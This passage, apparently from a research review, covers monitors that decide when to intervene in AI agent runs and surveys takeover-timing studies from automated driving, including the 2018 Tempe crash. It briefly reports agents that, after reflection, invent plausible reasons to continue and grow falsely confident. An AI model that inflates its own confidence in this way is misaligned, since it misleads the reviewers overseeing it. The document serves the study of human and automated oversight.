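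The monitor improved the average score in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent, and timing (live or after the fact). The average gain was 7.8 points, but nearly half of the total came from Qwen on household tasks, where it gained 18.6 points live and 25.9 after the fact. The other ten gains averaged 4.9 points, and Qwen gained only about 1 point on AppWorld with either timing.

Part of the benefit came from having a second attempt rather than from the advice. To measure this, the researchers also re-ran agents from the same steps without a message and subtracted any resulting change. This reduced Qwen's gain from 25.9 points to 17.3, and a gain for Gemma on the same tasks from 10.7 points to 5.0. For Qwen's live runs on AppWorld, it eliminated the gain.

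Training the monitor takes about 11 continuations for every original run, even though it needs only those with the adviser's help. A team has to collect new continuations for each agent, type of task and kind of help, and needs access to the agent's token probabilities. The agent's stated confidence was a poor substitute, since Gemma gave the maximum value at 86% of steps.

A live monitor may not need all this data. On AppWorld, Gemma scored 69.0% without help. After-the-fact monitoring raised this to 73.4% when the monitor learned from measured gains, but only to 69.3% when it learned from labels for whether each run failed. In live use, the same two monitors reached 73.6% and 72.5%, a difference within the normal variation of the tests.

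In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit from training on the results of interventions. Their monitor could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. They scored success as 1 and failure as −1, minus small penalties, and measured regret, the average loss compared with the best of the three choices. Training the same monitor design to predict the value of the intervention, instead of predicting failure, cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09.

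Two monitors were then compared on 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. The monitor triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% of runs, and the success rate was 37%. The monitor trained on intervention results handed over 35%, and the success rate was 45%. Handing over every run gave a success rate of 40%, so more help did not mean more success. Part of the second monitor's lead may come from better decisions about when to quit.

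Collecting the results of alternative actions took about twice as much computing as letting the agent continue. In another experiment, running only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen by uncertainty, preserved 92% of the gain. Branching at every step, as Li and colleagues did, may therefore be more than a working monitor needs.

### Triggers based on uncertainty

Methods that act on uncertainty alone are much easier to set up. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) introduced AUQ, in which the agent states its confidence at every step and explains its doubts. When its confidence falls below a threshold, the agent uses those doubts to reconsider the action several times. It then chooses the proposal with the best combination of agreement and confidence. The agent also keeps its earlier doubts in memory.

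AUQ raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% on 140 household tasks and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. On the household tasks, it recovered 20 of 51 failures (r of about 39%) and spoiled 5 of 89 successes (d of about 6%). The paper's main text gives these as 14.3% of failures and 3.6% of successes, but those percentages are shares of all 140 tasks. The break-even failure rate is about 13%, below the actual 36%.

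In one of the spoiled runs, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk. When asked to reconsider, it questioned whether the pen was a pencil, went to look in a drawer, and ran out of steps. Reflection could also make a failing agent more confident, because the agent invented a plausible reason to continue. A reviewer who relied on the agent's confidence after reflection could miss these failing runs.

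In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a small model hand a step to a larger one whenever the perplexity of its proposed action exceeded a threshold. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the words of that action. They used 100 past runs to set the threshold so that the small model would hand over about five steps per run.

On ALFWorld, the small model succeeded in 68.3% of runs alone and in 80.8% when it handed GPT-5.2 the steps it was uncertain about, which were about 15% of all steps. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 78.3%. Handing over randomly chosen steps gave 77.0%, so only about 4 of the 12.5 points gained came from choosing which steps to hand over, and the rest came from having a stronger helper. Many of the requests came late in the run, because the small model grew more uncertain as its problems worsened.

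A fixed rule to ask for help when uncertainty is high can also be wrong. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) introduces DIAL, which learns from examples whether high uncertainty makes help more or less useful in a particular setting. DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of model and task. On the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, another method that assumed the wrong relationship between uncertainty and the usefulness of help used 16 times as much computing as the unaided agent and lowered its success rate from 37.0% to 32.2%.

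Li and colleagues compared their monitor with the triggers from these three methods and two others. The monitor scored higher than the best of the five in 11 of 12 settings, by 2.9 points on average. The table gives live results on two of the benchmarks, as success rates for ALFWorld and average scores for WebShop.

| Setting | No help | AUQ | ReDAct | DIAL | Value of Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
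| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

Some of these differences are too small to be reliable, such as the one between DIAL and Value of Steering in the first row. The comparison also tests only the triggers of AUQ and DIAL, without AUQ's memory and repeated sampling or DIAL's method of improving actions. It is good evidence that learning from many signals improves the timing of help, but it doesn't establish that the complete AUQ and DIAL systems would perform worse by the same amount.

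### Requested and scheduled reviews

An agent can also ask for a review when it thinks it is stuck, or the system can schedule one every few steps. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The system saves a checkpoint before every action. At each review, another call to the same language model decides whether the agent should continue or go back. To go back, the system restores an earlier checkpoint but keeps a note of what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

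The agent can only request a review, so its doubts don't automatically undo any work. The time until the next scheduled review also varies, normally between four and eight steps, and is shorter when the reviewer has found signs of trouble. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without this system. The versions with reviews did better:

| When reviews happen | Success | Reviews per task | Rollbacks per task |
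|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the agent asks | 73.4% | 3.7 | 0.86 |
| Fixed schedule only | 74.5% | 6.1 | 0.51 |
| Adjustable schedule only | 72.3% | 6.1 | 0.54 |
| Requests and fixed schedule | 69.0% | 7.8 | 1.17 |
| Requests and adjustable schedule | 76.8% | 7.1 | 0.92 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 271 tasks, so the best version completed about six more tasks than the fixed schedule. For a small review budget, the first two rows are more striking, because waiting for the agent to ask took about 40% fewer reviews than the fixed schedule and gave almost the same success rate. This approach relies on an agent that can tell when it is stuck.

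Restoring checkpoints helped only when the agent also kept notes on what it had learned. The success rate was 69.4% when the system restored checkpoints without keeping notes, and 70.5% when it kept notes without restoring checkpoints. GA-Rollback, an earlier method that rolled back about three times per task, lowered DeepSeek-V3's success rate to 53.5%.

### Why the two main studies reached different conclusions

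Vasudev and colleagues found that intervening mostly did harm, while Li and colleagues found that selective help was useful in every setting they tried. Their interventions differed greatly. Vasudev and colleagues' critic could undo an action or give a general warning, often several times and from the first step. Li and colleagues' adviser diagnosed the problem and proposed a next action, at most once per run in the main tests.

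The limit on disturbing successful runs also matters. When Li and colleagues gave help at a random step of Qwen's successful AppWorld runs, up to 32% of them failed, depending on the kind of help. Qwen succeeded in 65.5% of its runs there, so if help were given in every run and 32% of the successful ones failed, about 21% of all runs would be spoiled. The help would have to recover 61% of failures to offset this. If the monitor disturbed only 10% of successful runs, and these failed equally often, d would fall to 3.2% and recovering just over 6% of failures would be enough.

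Li and colleagues' results are consistent with the warning that indiscriminate help is dangerous. Helping every AppWorld run once, at a step chosen from training data, lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 percentage points. The same approach raised Qwen's success rate on household tasks from 52.5% to 69.0%, close to the 71.1% the live monitor achieved. Being selective matters less when many runs are failing and the help often works.

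The agents and tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. On ALFWorld, which both studies used, Vasudev and colleagues' agents failed at least 84% of the time, while Li and colleagues' two agents failed 25% and 48% of the time. The 82% break-even point from the earlier pilot would have ruled out helping either of Li and colleagues' agents, but both improved. The break-even point is specific to the agent and the kind of help it receives, so a team that changes either one needs to measure it again.

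### People as the source of help

The helper in all these experiments was software, so they provide no estimates of r or d for human reviewers. A person may know something that no model in the system does, such as which directory holds the only copy of an experiment, so r could be much higher. But much of the disruption came from how the agents reacted to being interrupted, so a person who only asked "Are you sure?" might lead an agent to abandon a correct answer, as the critic did.

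Repeating Li and colleagues' design with human reviewers would take about 340 hours of review, even if they spent only one minute on each of the roughly 20,000 steps at which help was possible. Vasudev and colleagues' pilot is much more practical, since a team could run 50 tasks with a human reviewer and the same 50 without one. But it would give only rough estimates of r and d, especially if the agent nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded.

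## Driving-simulator experiments on taking back control

Experiments on automated driving, usually run in a simulator, put a person in the helper's role and measure what they do when the car needs help.

A takeover request is an alert telling the driver to take control because the car is about to reach a limit of its automation, such as a stationary vehicle in its lane or a stretch of road without lane markings. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes an unusually long one. The driver's reclined seat first returned to upright. A red steering wheel then appeared on the display, and a voice said that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and then continuously for the last five, after which the car stopped. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev,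 Salameh and Goebel, 2024) puts the usual length at a few seconds, in which the driver has to take the wheel and pedals and then deal with whatever the car couldn't.

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in without being prompted. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when prompted. At level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds. A level 2 driver is like the Pac-Man teacher that watched constantly, and a level 3 driver is like the one that waited to be called.

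### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of results, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. Takeover time runs from the alert, or from the appearance of the hazard if there is no alert, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres.

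Many of the studies compared two conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence about causes:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| More warning time | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
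| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Drivers take back control more slowly when they have more time to do it, so takeover time partly reflects how rushed they are. The longest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers who aren't rushed may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel.

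Holding a device slows drivers largely for a physical reason, since moving their arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. A conversation slows them much less. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists results from an experiment in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level.

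The overall mean of 2.72 seconds probably underestimates how long a driver's first real takeover would take. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, and practice makes drivers faster. The averages also leave out people who never responded. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency because they are in no danger. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained and already watching the road, so the difference doesn't show how much simulators slow people down.

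### Fast responses can be bad ones

Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*. Shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. Responding quickly doesn't necessarily cause crashes, since an imminent collision makes drivers hurry and also makes a crash more likely. Still, a designer can't treat a short takeover time as proof of a good alert.

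The two reviews differ on the effects of traffic and urgency. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were about 11% shorter in heavy traffic than on an empty road, possibly because drivers were paying more attention. They also found longer takeover times after urgent requests, whereas Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found shorter ones. Comparisons between experiments can mislead because the cars, roads and tasks also differ. Direct comparisons of traffic levels suggest that traffic lengthens takeover times, but there are few of them.

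Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures in use and no accepted standard. A driver who brakes hard may score well on distance from the obstacle but badly on comfort, and could endanger the car behind.

### How much warning to give

The time budget is how long the driver has between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit. Seven seconds is a common choice, but in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budget ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. Eight of those 11 studies recommended at least the longest budget they had tested, so some of the recommendations might have been higher if the researchers had tried longer budgets. A study that tested budgets up to 60 seconds settled on 10.

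Extra warning mostly gives drivers more time to act after they have taken control. When one of these studies lengthened the warning from 3 to 15 seconds, average takeover time rose only from 2.07 to 3.08 seconds, so the time left before the car reached its limit grew from about 1 second to 12.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget separately for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

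The average takeover time calculated from the published recommendations is 2.65 seconds, and the average buffer is 6 seconds. About 70% of the warning time is therefore for what happens after the driver first touches the controls. A reviewer can press a button before understanding what an agent is about to do, just as a driver can turn the wheel before understanding the situation.

An average is a poor basis for the budget because some drivers take much longer. In another experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times were log-normally distributed, as response times often are, about 8% would have taken more than 7 seconds. The situation wasn't urgent, so some could probably have been faster.

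Too much warning can also cause problems, because a driver who cannot yet see any reason for the request may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve as the time budget grows, peak, and then slowly decline, but they have not yet fitted this pattern to data. The best budget also depends on speed. In one study they cite, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

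### Predicting the driver

*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) predicted how the person receiving an alert would respond, whereas importance scores and failure predictors describe the agent and its situation. Using data from the ten seconds before a takeover request, a neural network estimated whether the driver would take over, how quickly, and how well. Its inputs included eye movements, heart rate, sweating, the driver's current task, the car's speed and position, and a questionnaire about stress and workload.

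Twenty people aged 18 to 30 drove a simple simulator with a single 30-inch screen, and the researchers analysed data from 17 of them. While the car drove itself, the participants talked, used their phones, read articles or solved arithmetic problems. To take over, they had to press two buttons on the steering wheel at once. The researchers grouped takeover times as under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, or over 6.1 seconds. They rated the quality of each takeover by how far the car moved sideways to avoid an obstacle. They rated moving over by one lane best, swerving further worse, and staying in the blocked lane worst.

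| Prediction | DeepTake's accuracy | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver takes over | 96% | 92% |
| How quickly | 93% | 73% |
| How well | 83% | 82% |

DeepTake outperformed the alternatives most clearly in predicting takeover time. In predicting takeover quality, it was hardly better than the best alternative. Accuracy can also mislead when one outcome is much more common than the others. If drivers took over in 90% of cases, for instance, a program that always predicted a takeover would be right 90% of the time without ever identifying a driver who wouldn't respond.

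Pakdamanian and colleagues report about two million observations, but these are sensor readings from only 765 events, 45 for each of 17 young drivers. They made their predictions from recorded data, so the study doesn't show whether using the predictions to time alerts would make driving safer.

### Why a good alert needs both predictions

A car that predicts only its own limits can't determine whether its driver will be ready in time. Suppose the automation will reach its limit in ten seconds, and the designer has chosen a six-second buffer between the driver being ready and that limit. If the driver is watching the road and needs two seconds to get ready, the car should give the alert two seconds from now. If the driver is holding a tablet and needs four, the car should give it immediately. Had the car detected the problem only seven seconds ahead, the driver with the tablet could not have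 had the full buffer, so the car should also have started to slow down.

A prediction about the driver is not enough by itself either. A driver absorbed in a film may need eight seconds to take over, but on an empty motorway there may be no reason to interrupt. Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest using this prediction before any hazard appears. If the driver would need more warning than the car's sensors can provide, the car can tell the driver to pay less attention to the other task.

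In the formula for the value of a review, the car's prediction helps estimate q and L, while the driver's state affects r and d. If the chance of an error is 0.3 and the loss is 20, a driver who recovers from 80% of errors prevents an average loss of 4.8, and one who recovers from 10% prevents only 0.6. If interrupting the driver causes a loss of 1, an alert is justified for the first driver, but the car needs another plan for the second, such as stopping.

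Takeover time depends partly on how much warning the driver gets, which complicates adaptive warnings. A driver who took over in three seconds when given seven seconds of warning may take longer when given 15. The system therefore has to predict how the driver would respond to each warning time it might offer, which requires data from drivers given different amounts of warning. Liang (2026) develops adaptive warning times in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*.

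### When alerts are wrong

Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, doing something else while it is silent. False alarms give drivers a reason to ignore the next alert. If the system has failed to warn them before, they have reason to keep watching the road, which removes much of the alert's benefit.

In the DeepTake experiment, each driver faced 18 real hazards with an alarm, 9 real hazards without one, and 18 false alarms. Half of the alarms were false, and a driver who looked up only when an alarm sounded would have missed a third of the hazards. The researchers told drivers beforehand that the system might fail to warn them and that they were responsible for safety throughout.

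When a hazard was real, the car strayed slightly less from its path with an alarm than without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers also steered more abruptly after an alarm. The experiment can't show how much false alarms reduce compliance, because everyone received the same mixture of true and false alarms and no comparison group had reliable alarms. Its labels also don't separate good decisions from bad ones, because the researchers counted a driver who looked up, saw that the road was clear and correctly ignored a false alarm as not taking over, just like a driver who missed a real hazard.

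In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how drivers respond to a car's suggestions when those suggestions may be wrong. They first asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from decisions such as following or ignoring a correct suggestion to avoid a collision. Then, in two simulator experiments with 54 people each, they compared drivers' decisions with those that would be best given these ratings and the car's accuracy.

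Suppose following a correct suggestion to swerve is worth 8, ignoring it costs 10, following a wrong one costs 2, and ignoring a wrong one costs nothing. If the suggestion is correct with probability p, then

value of following = 8p − 2(1 − p)

value of ignoring = −10p

Following the alarm is better whenever p is above 10%. With these invented numbers, a driver should follow it even if eight out of nine alarms are false, as long as false alarms don't make later responses slower or less careful.

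When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices came close to the best ones. With less time, they tended to make the same cautious choice, such as always avoiding a possible collision, whatever the car suggested. An accurate suggestion can therefore have little effect if it comes too late for the driver to weigh it. The 3.5-second figure applies to simple driving choices, and somebody deciding whether a database command is safe would need far longer.

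### Watching for rare events

At level 2, the driver has to notice problems without an alert. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding and stressful, although they had no driving to do.

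Drivers in one study detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). With a decline of this size, a driver who noticed 90 out of 100 hazards at first would later notice 63, and would miss 37 instead of 10. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reported that in a second study by researchers from the same team, drivers' ability to respond fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes.

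*Underload on the Road* reviews research on sustained attention going back to studies of wartime radar operators and reports that performance falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. The decline tends to be worse when the task is undemanding and the events to watch for are rare. Real hazards are much rarer than those in a 40-minute experiment, so attention could fall further on the road.

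Vigilance seems to decline more under automation than in manual driving. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024) found a steeper decline under automation. The evidence was weaker in *Mind the road*, a simulator study that also recorded brain activity. Reaction times to hazards rose slightly over time under automation and stayed stable in manual driving, but the overall difference between the two was not significant. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) likewise describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed.

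Takeover requests spare the driver this long watch, but only for problems that the car detects. If the car classifies an obstacle as empty road, no request is triggered, just as nothing caused the coding agent with the full disk to hesitate. Only a driver who is already watching can then prevent the crash. As the automation improves, such moments become rarer and it gets harder to stay alert for them.

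### Agents that can pause

A moving car can't safely pause while its driver works out what is happening, because stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous. Many software agents can safely wait. An agent about to delete a directory can hold the command for an hour while a reviewer finds out what the directory contains. Hoque and colleagues' robots also stood still until somebody responded.

This makes the exact timings from driving studies a poor guide for such agents. If an agent reliably stops before every risky action, the reviewer doesn't need a seven-second warning or a buffer. Predicting how quickly the reviewer will respond is still useful, but mainly for estimating the delay. Predicting how well the reviewer will judge the action matters more. A tired reviewer with unlimited time may still approve a harmful command, and a system that could predict this might do better to wait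 until morning or ask someone else.

A reviewer also needs much longer than a driver to understand the problem. A driver can often see the obstacle through the windscreen, whereas the reason a command is dangerous may lie a hundred steps back in the record. The experts who labelled failed runs for Who&When took about 27 minutes per run. An alert that includes the relevant earlier steps could save a reviewer much more time than one that only arrives sooner.

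The findings about attention are more likely to carry over, because they depend on the person rather than the vehicle. Someone who watches a reliable software agent for hours also has little to do and rarely sees a serious mistake. But nobody in these driving experiments reviewed software, so the 30% decline in 40 minutes is a reason for concern about reviewers, not an estimate of how much their attention would decline. Practice might help reviewers as it helps drivers, who were about a second faster at their second takeover, but reviewers who learn to approve commands faster don't necessarily judge them better.

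Whether an agent can pause depends on the task as well as the software. When an agent is trading shares, defending a network against an attack or talking to a customer on the phone, the situation keeps changing while it waits. Even an agent copying files may leave a system half updated if it stops at the wrong step. For these tasks, the designer needs to place the request for human input at the last point where stopping is still safe, and to choose in advance what the agent will do if nobody answers, as the designer of a level 4 car does.

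## Records from automated vehicles on the road

On real roads, many takeovers happen without any request from the car. Recordings of ordinary driving show when drivers take over and what the car was doing at the time, but not what would have happened if they had left the automation on.

### Who acts first

Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after. It includes video of the road, the car's speed, the driver's use of the wheel and pedals, and the state of the automation. About two-thirds of the recordings come from factory-installed systems.

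About 60% of the takeovers had an ordinary explanation, such as a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light. For their main analysis, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. The sorting was imprecise, as a second round of labelling on 325 recordings agreed with the first 79% of the time.

Drivers braked or steered in most of the 6,206 takeovers, and in 65.6% of those cases they began before the automation switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake commonly switches the automation off. Drivers therefore seem to have started most of these takeovers, but they may not have noticed the danger before the car detected it. In a smaller set of 308 takeovers behind a slower vehicle, 242 began with the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, and only 12 had no recorded driver input.

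The car's signals may sometimes have failed to show the danger. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the most safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the video showed the vehicle, but the recorded signals omitted it, registered it late or didn't match the video. A risk score computed from those signals would have been based on little evidence of the danger. However, the recordings don't include the factory systems' internal data, so some of those systems may have tracked the vehicle correctly.

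Taking over doesn't end the danger immediately, because braking takes time to slow the car. A common measure of danger is the time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the gap was still closing when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

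No one knows how many of these takeovers prevented a crash. Tesla owners interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described taking over before a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car to complete it. Some of those takeovers may have been unnecessary. A count of takeovers therefore measures how often drivers were worried, which is only loosely related to how often the car was about to fail.

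### How fast the gap is closing

Wang and Zhou also tested whether a takeover becomes more likely when the car lets a gap close faster than a person would. Their measure, looming, is the closing speed divided by the gap:

looming = closing speed / gap

Looming roughly describes how quickly the vehicle ahead seems to grow in the driver's view. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 3 metres per second has a looming of 0.10 per second.

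To estimate what a person would have done, the researchers fitted a model of braking to 822 recordings of drivers who had just taken over. They start the model from the car's actual speed and position one second earlier, with the same vehicle ahead, and simulate that second of driving. Excess looming is the amount by which the car's looming exceeds the model's. If the simulated car had slowed and was closing at only 2.7 metres per second at the same distance, its looming would be 0.09 and the excess would be 0.01.

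Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of the automation switching off in the next quarter-second by about 20% (plausible range 10% to 31%), after allowing for speed, looming itself and other factors. In the sample, the automation switched off in about 1.8% of quarter-seconds, so a 20% increase in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The rate in everyday driving is probably different, because the researchers chose which stretches without a takeover to include.

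The result supports the idea that drivers take over when the car brakes less than they would, but excess looming adds little to prediction. Including it raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765, and a more flexible model that used the recent movements of both vehicles did about as well without it.

### Predicting takeovers seconds ahead

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) made an early attempt at prediction in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, using a model's disagreements with human drivers rather than real takeovers. They trained the model to steer and choose a speed from video recorded in Switzerland, and counted a failure whenever its choices differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount. They then trained a second model to predict these failures up to two seconds ahead. They used separate recordings to train the two models, because the driving model makes unusually few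 errors on recordings it has already seen.

This approach provides many examples without risking a crash, but a difference from the human driver is not necessarily a mistake. Two drivers can safely take the same bend at different speeds. The choice may hardly matter, as with a small value gap.

Wang and Zhou's alarm predicts actual takeovers. They tested it on stretches of up to three seconds in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, using drivers whose data had not been used in training:

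| False alarms, per stretch without a takeover | Takeovers caught | Caught at least 1 second early | Median warning when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33% | 20% | 1.00 s |
| 5.3% | 48% | 29% | 1.25 s |
| 11.6% | 58% | 38% | 1.25 s |

Converting these false-alarm rates into alarms per hour requires knowing how often such stretches occur. If a driver met 60 of them an hour, a rate of 5.3% would mean about three false alarms an hour. The warnings are also short compared with the several seconds that drivers get in most simulator experiments.

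*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, does measure false alarms per hour. It contains 162 hours of driving by 150 people, with 1,793 takeovers and video of both the road and the driver. When the threshold allowed one false alarm per hour, the prediction system caught 28% of takeovers, with a warning of 3.0 seconds, the longest the test could record. But the system had data on the driver's use of the controls, which can reveal that a takeover has already begun. Without that data, no system caught more than 2% of takeovers.

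These takeovers are probably hard to predict partly because many were planned turns and stops, which depend on where the driver wants to go. The models that did best with the driver's inputs did hardly better than chance without them, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining signals contain little advance information. Both datasets rely largely on volunteers who had installed recording equipment in their cars, so the drivers may be more interested in automation than most.

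A more basic problem is that these systems learn from the moments when drivers took over. If a driver misses a hazard and avoids it only by luck, the system has no takeover to learn from, and an alarm at that moment would count as false. Such a system may best predict the takeovers in which the driver least needs an alert.

### What disengagement reports leave out

Official statistics have the same gap. In September 2014, California began a programme that let companies test automated cars on public roads with a test driver at the wheel. Companies had to report every collision, as well as disengagements, when a car had to leave automated mode (*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, 2021). The annual reports gave the date, place and cause of each disengagement and the miles each car had driven (*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems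 Using Recurrent Events Data*, 2021).

A disengagement can start when the car detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands over control, or when the driver steps in though the car has detected nothing wrong. If neither notices the danger and no collision follows, there is nothing to report. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that imperfect supervision also leads drivers to step in when they don't need to. It adds that better automation probably makes drivers less able to step in when they should.

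Reported disengagements can therefore fall even as test drivers miss more dangerous situations. Suppose a company's cars get into 1,000 dangerous situations in a year and the drivers catch 90% of them. The company reports 900 disengagements, and the drivers miss 100 situations. The next year, better software halves dangerous situations to 500, but the drivers are bored and catch only 60%. Reported disengagements fall to 300, while missed situations double to 200.

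The measured link between disengagements and crashes also depends on which records researchers use. A study of California's reports up to January 2017, cited in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), found one accident for every 178 disengagements. But in the crash records analysed in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), a collision immediately followed 68% of disengagements. The second figure is high because every sequence in that sample ended in a crash. Neither figure shows how many crashes the drivers prevented.

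### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had the job of watching the road continuously and taking control in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

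| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 | The car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The car recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
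| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The design relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second.

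The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works.

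An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late, since drivers in takeover experiments need 2.7 seconds on average. The unstable classification was an earlier sign of trouble, and a score based on how often it changed could have risen more than two seconds before impact. Whether that score would have been useful depends on how often classifications also changed around harmless objects.

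Uber also had a camera inside the car that recorded where the operator was looking, and anyone who regularly watched samples of the video could have noticed a habit of looking down. The NTSB found that the company had the tools to oversee its operators but didn't use them adequately.

The car in this crash, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. To estimate what would have happened with Volvo's system on, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and even if the driver did nothing, automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of the 20 versions and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so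 the real system might have done worse.

### Remote helpers for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to watch the road. When a car is unsure what to do, it can send a request to a person in a remote centre, who may be helping cars in several cities. In early 2026, Aurora (2026), Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and three other companies described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. The rules at four of them were:

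| Company | Who starts a request | What the helper may do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | The truck | Give information or advice |
| Tesla | The car or a passenger | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | The car | Answer questions and suggest a path |
| Zoox | The car | Assess the scene and suggest a path |

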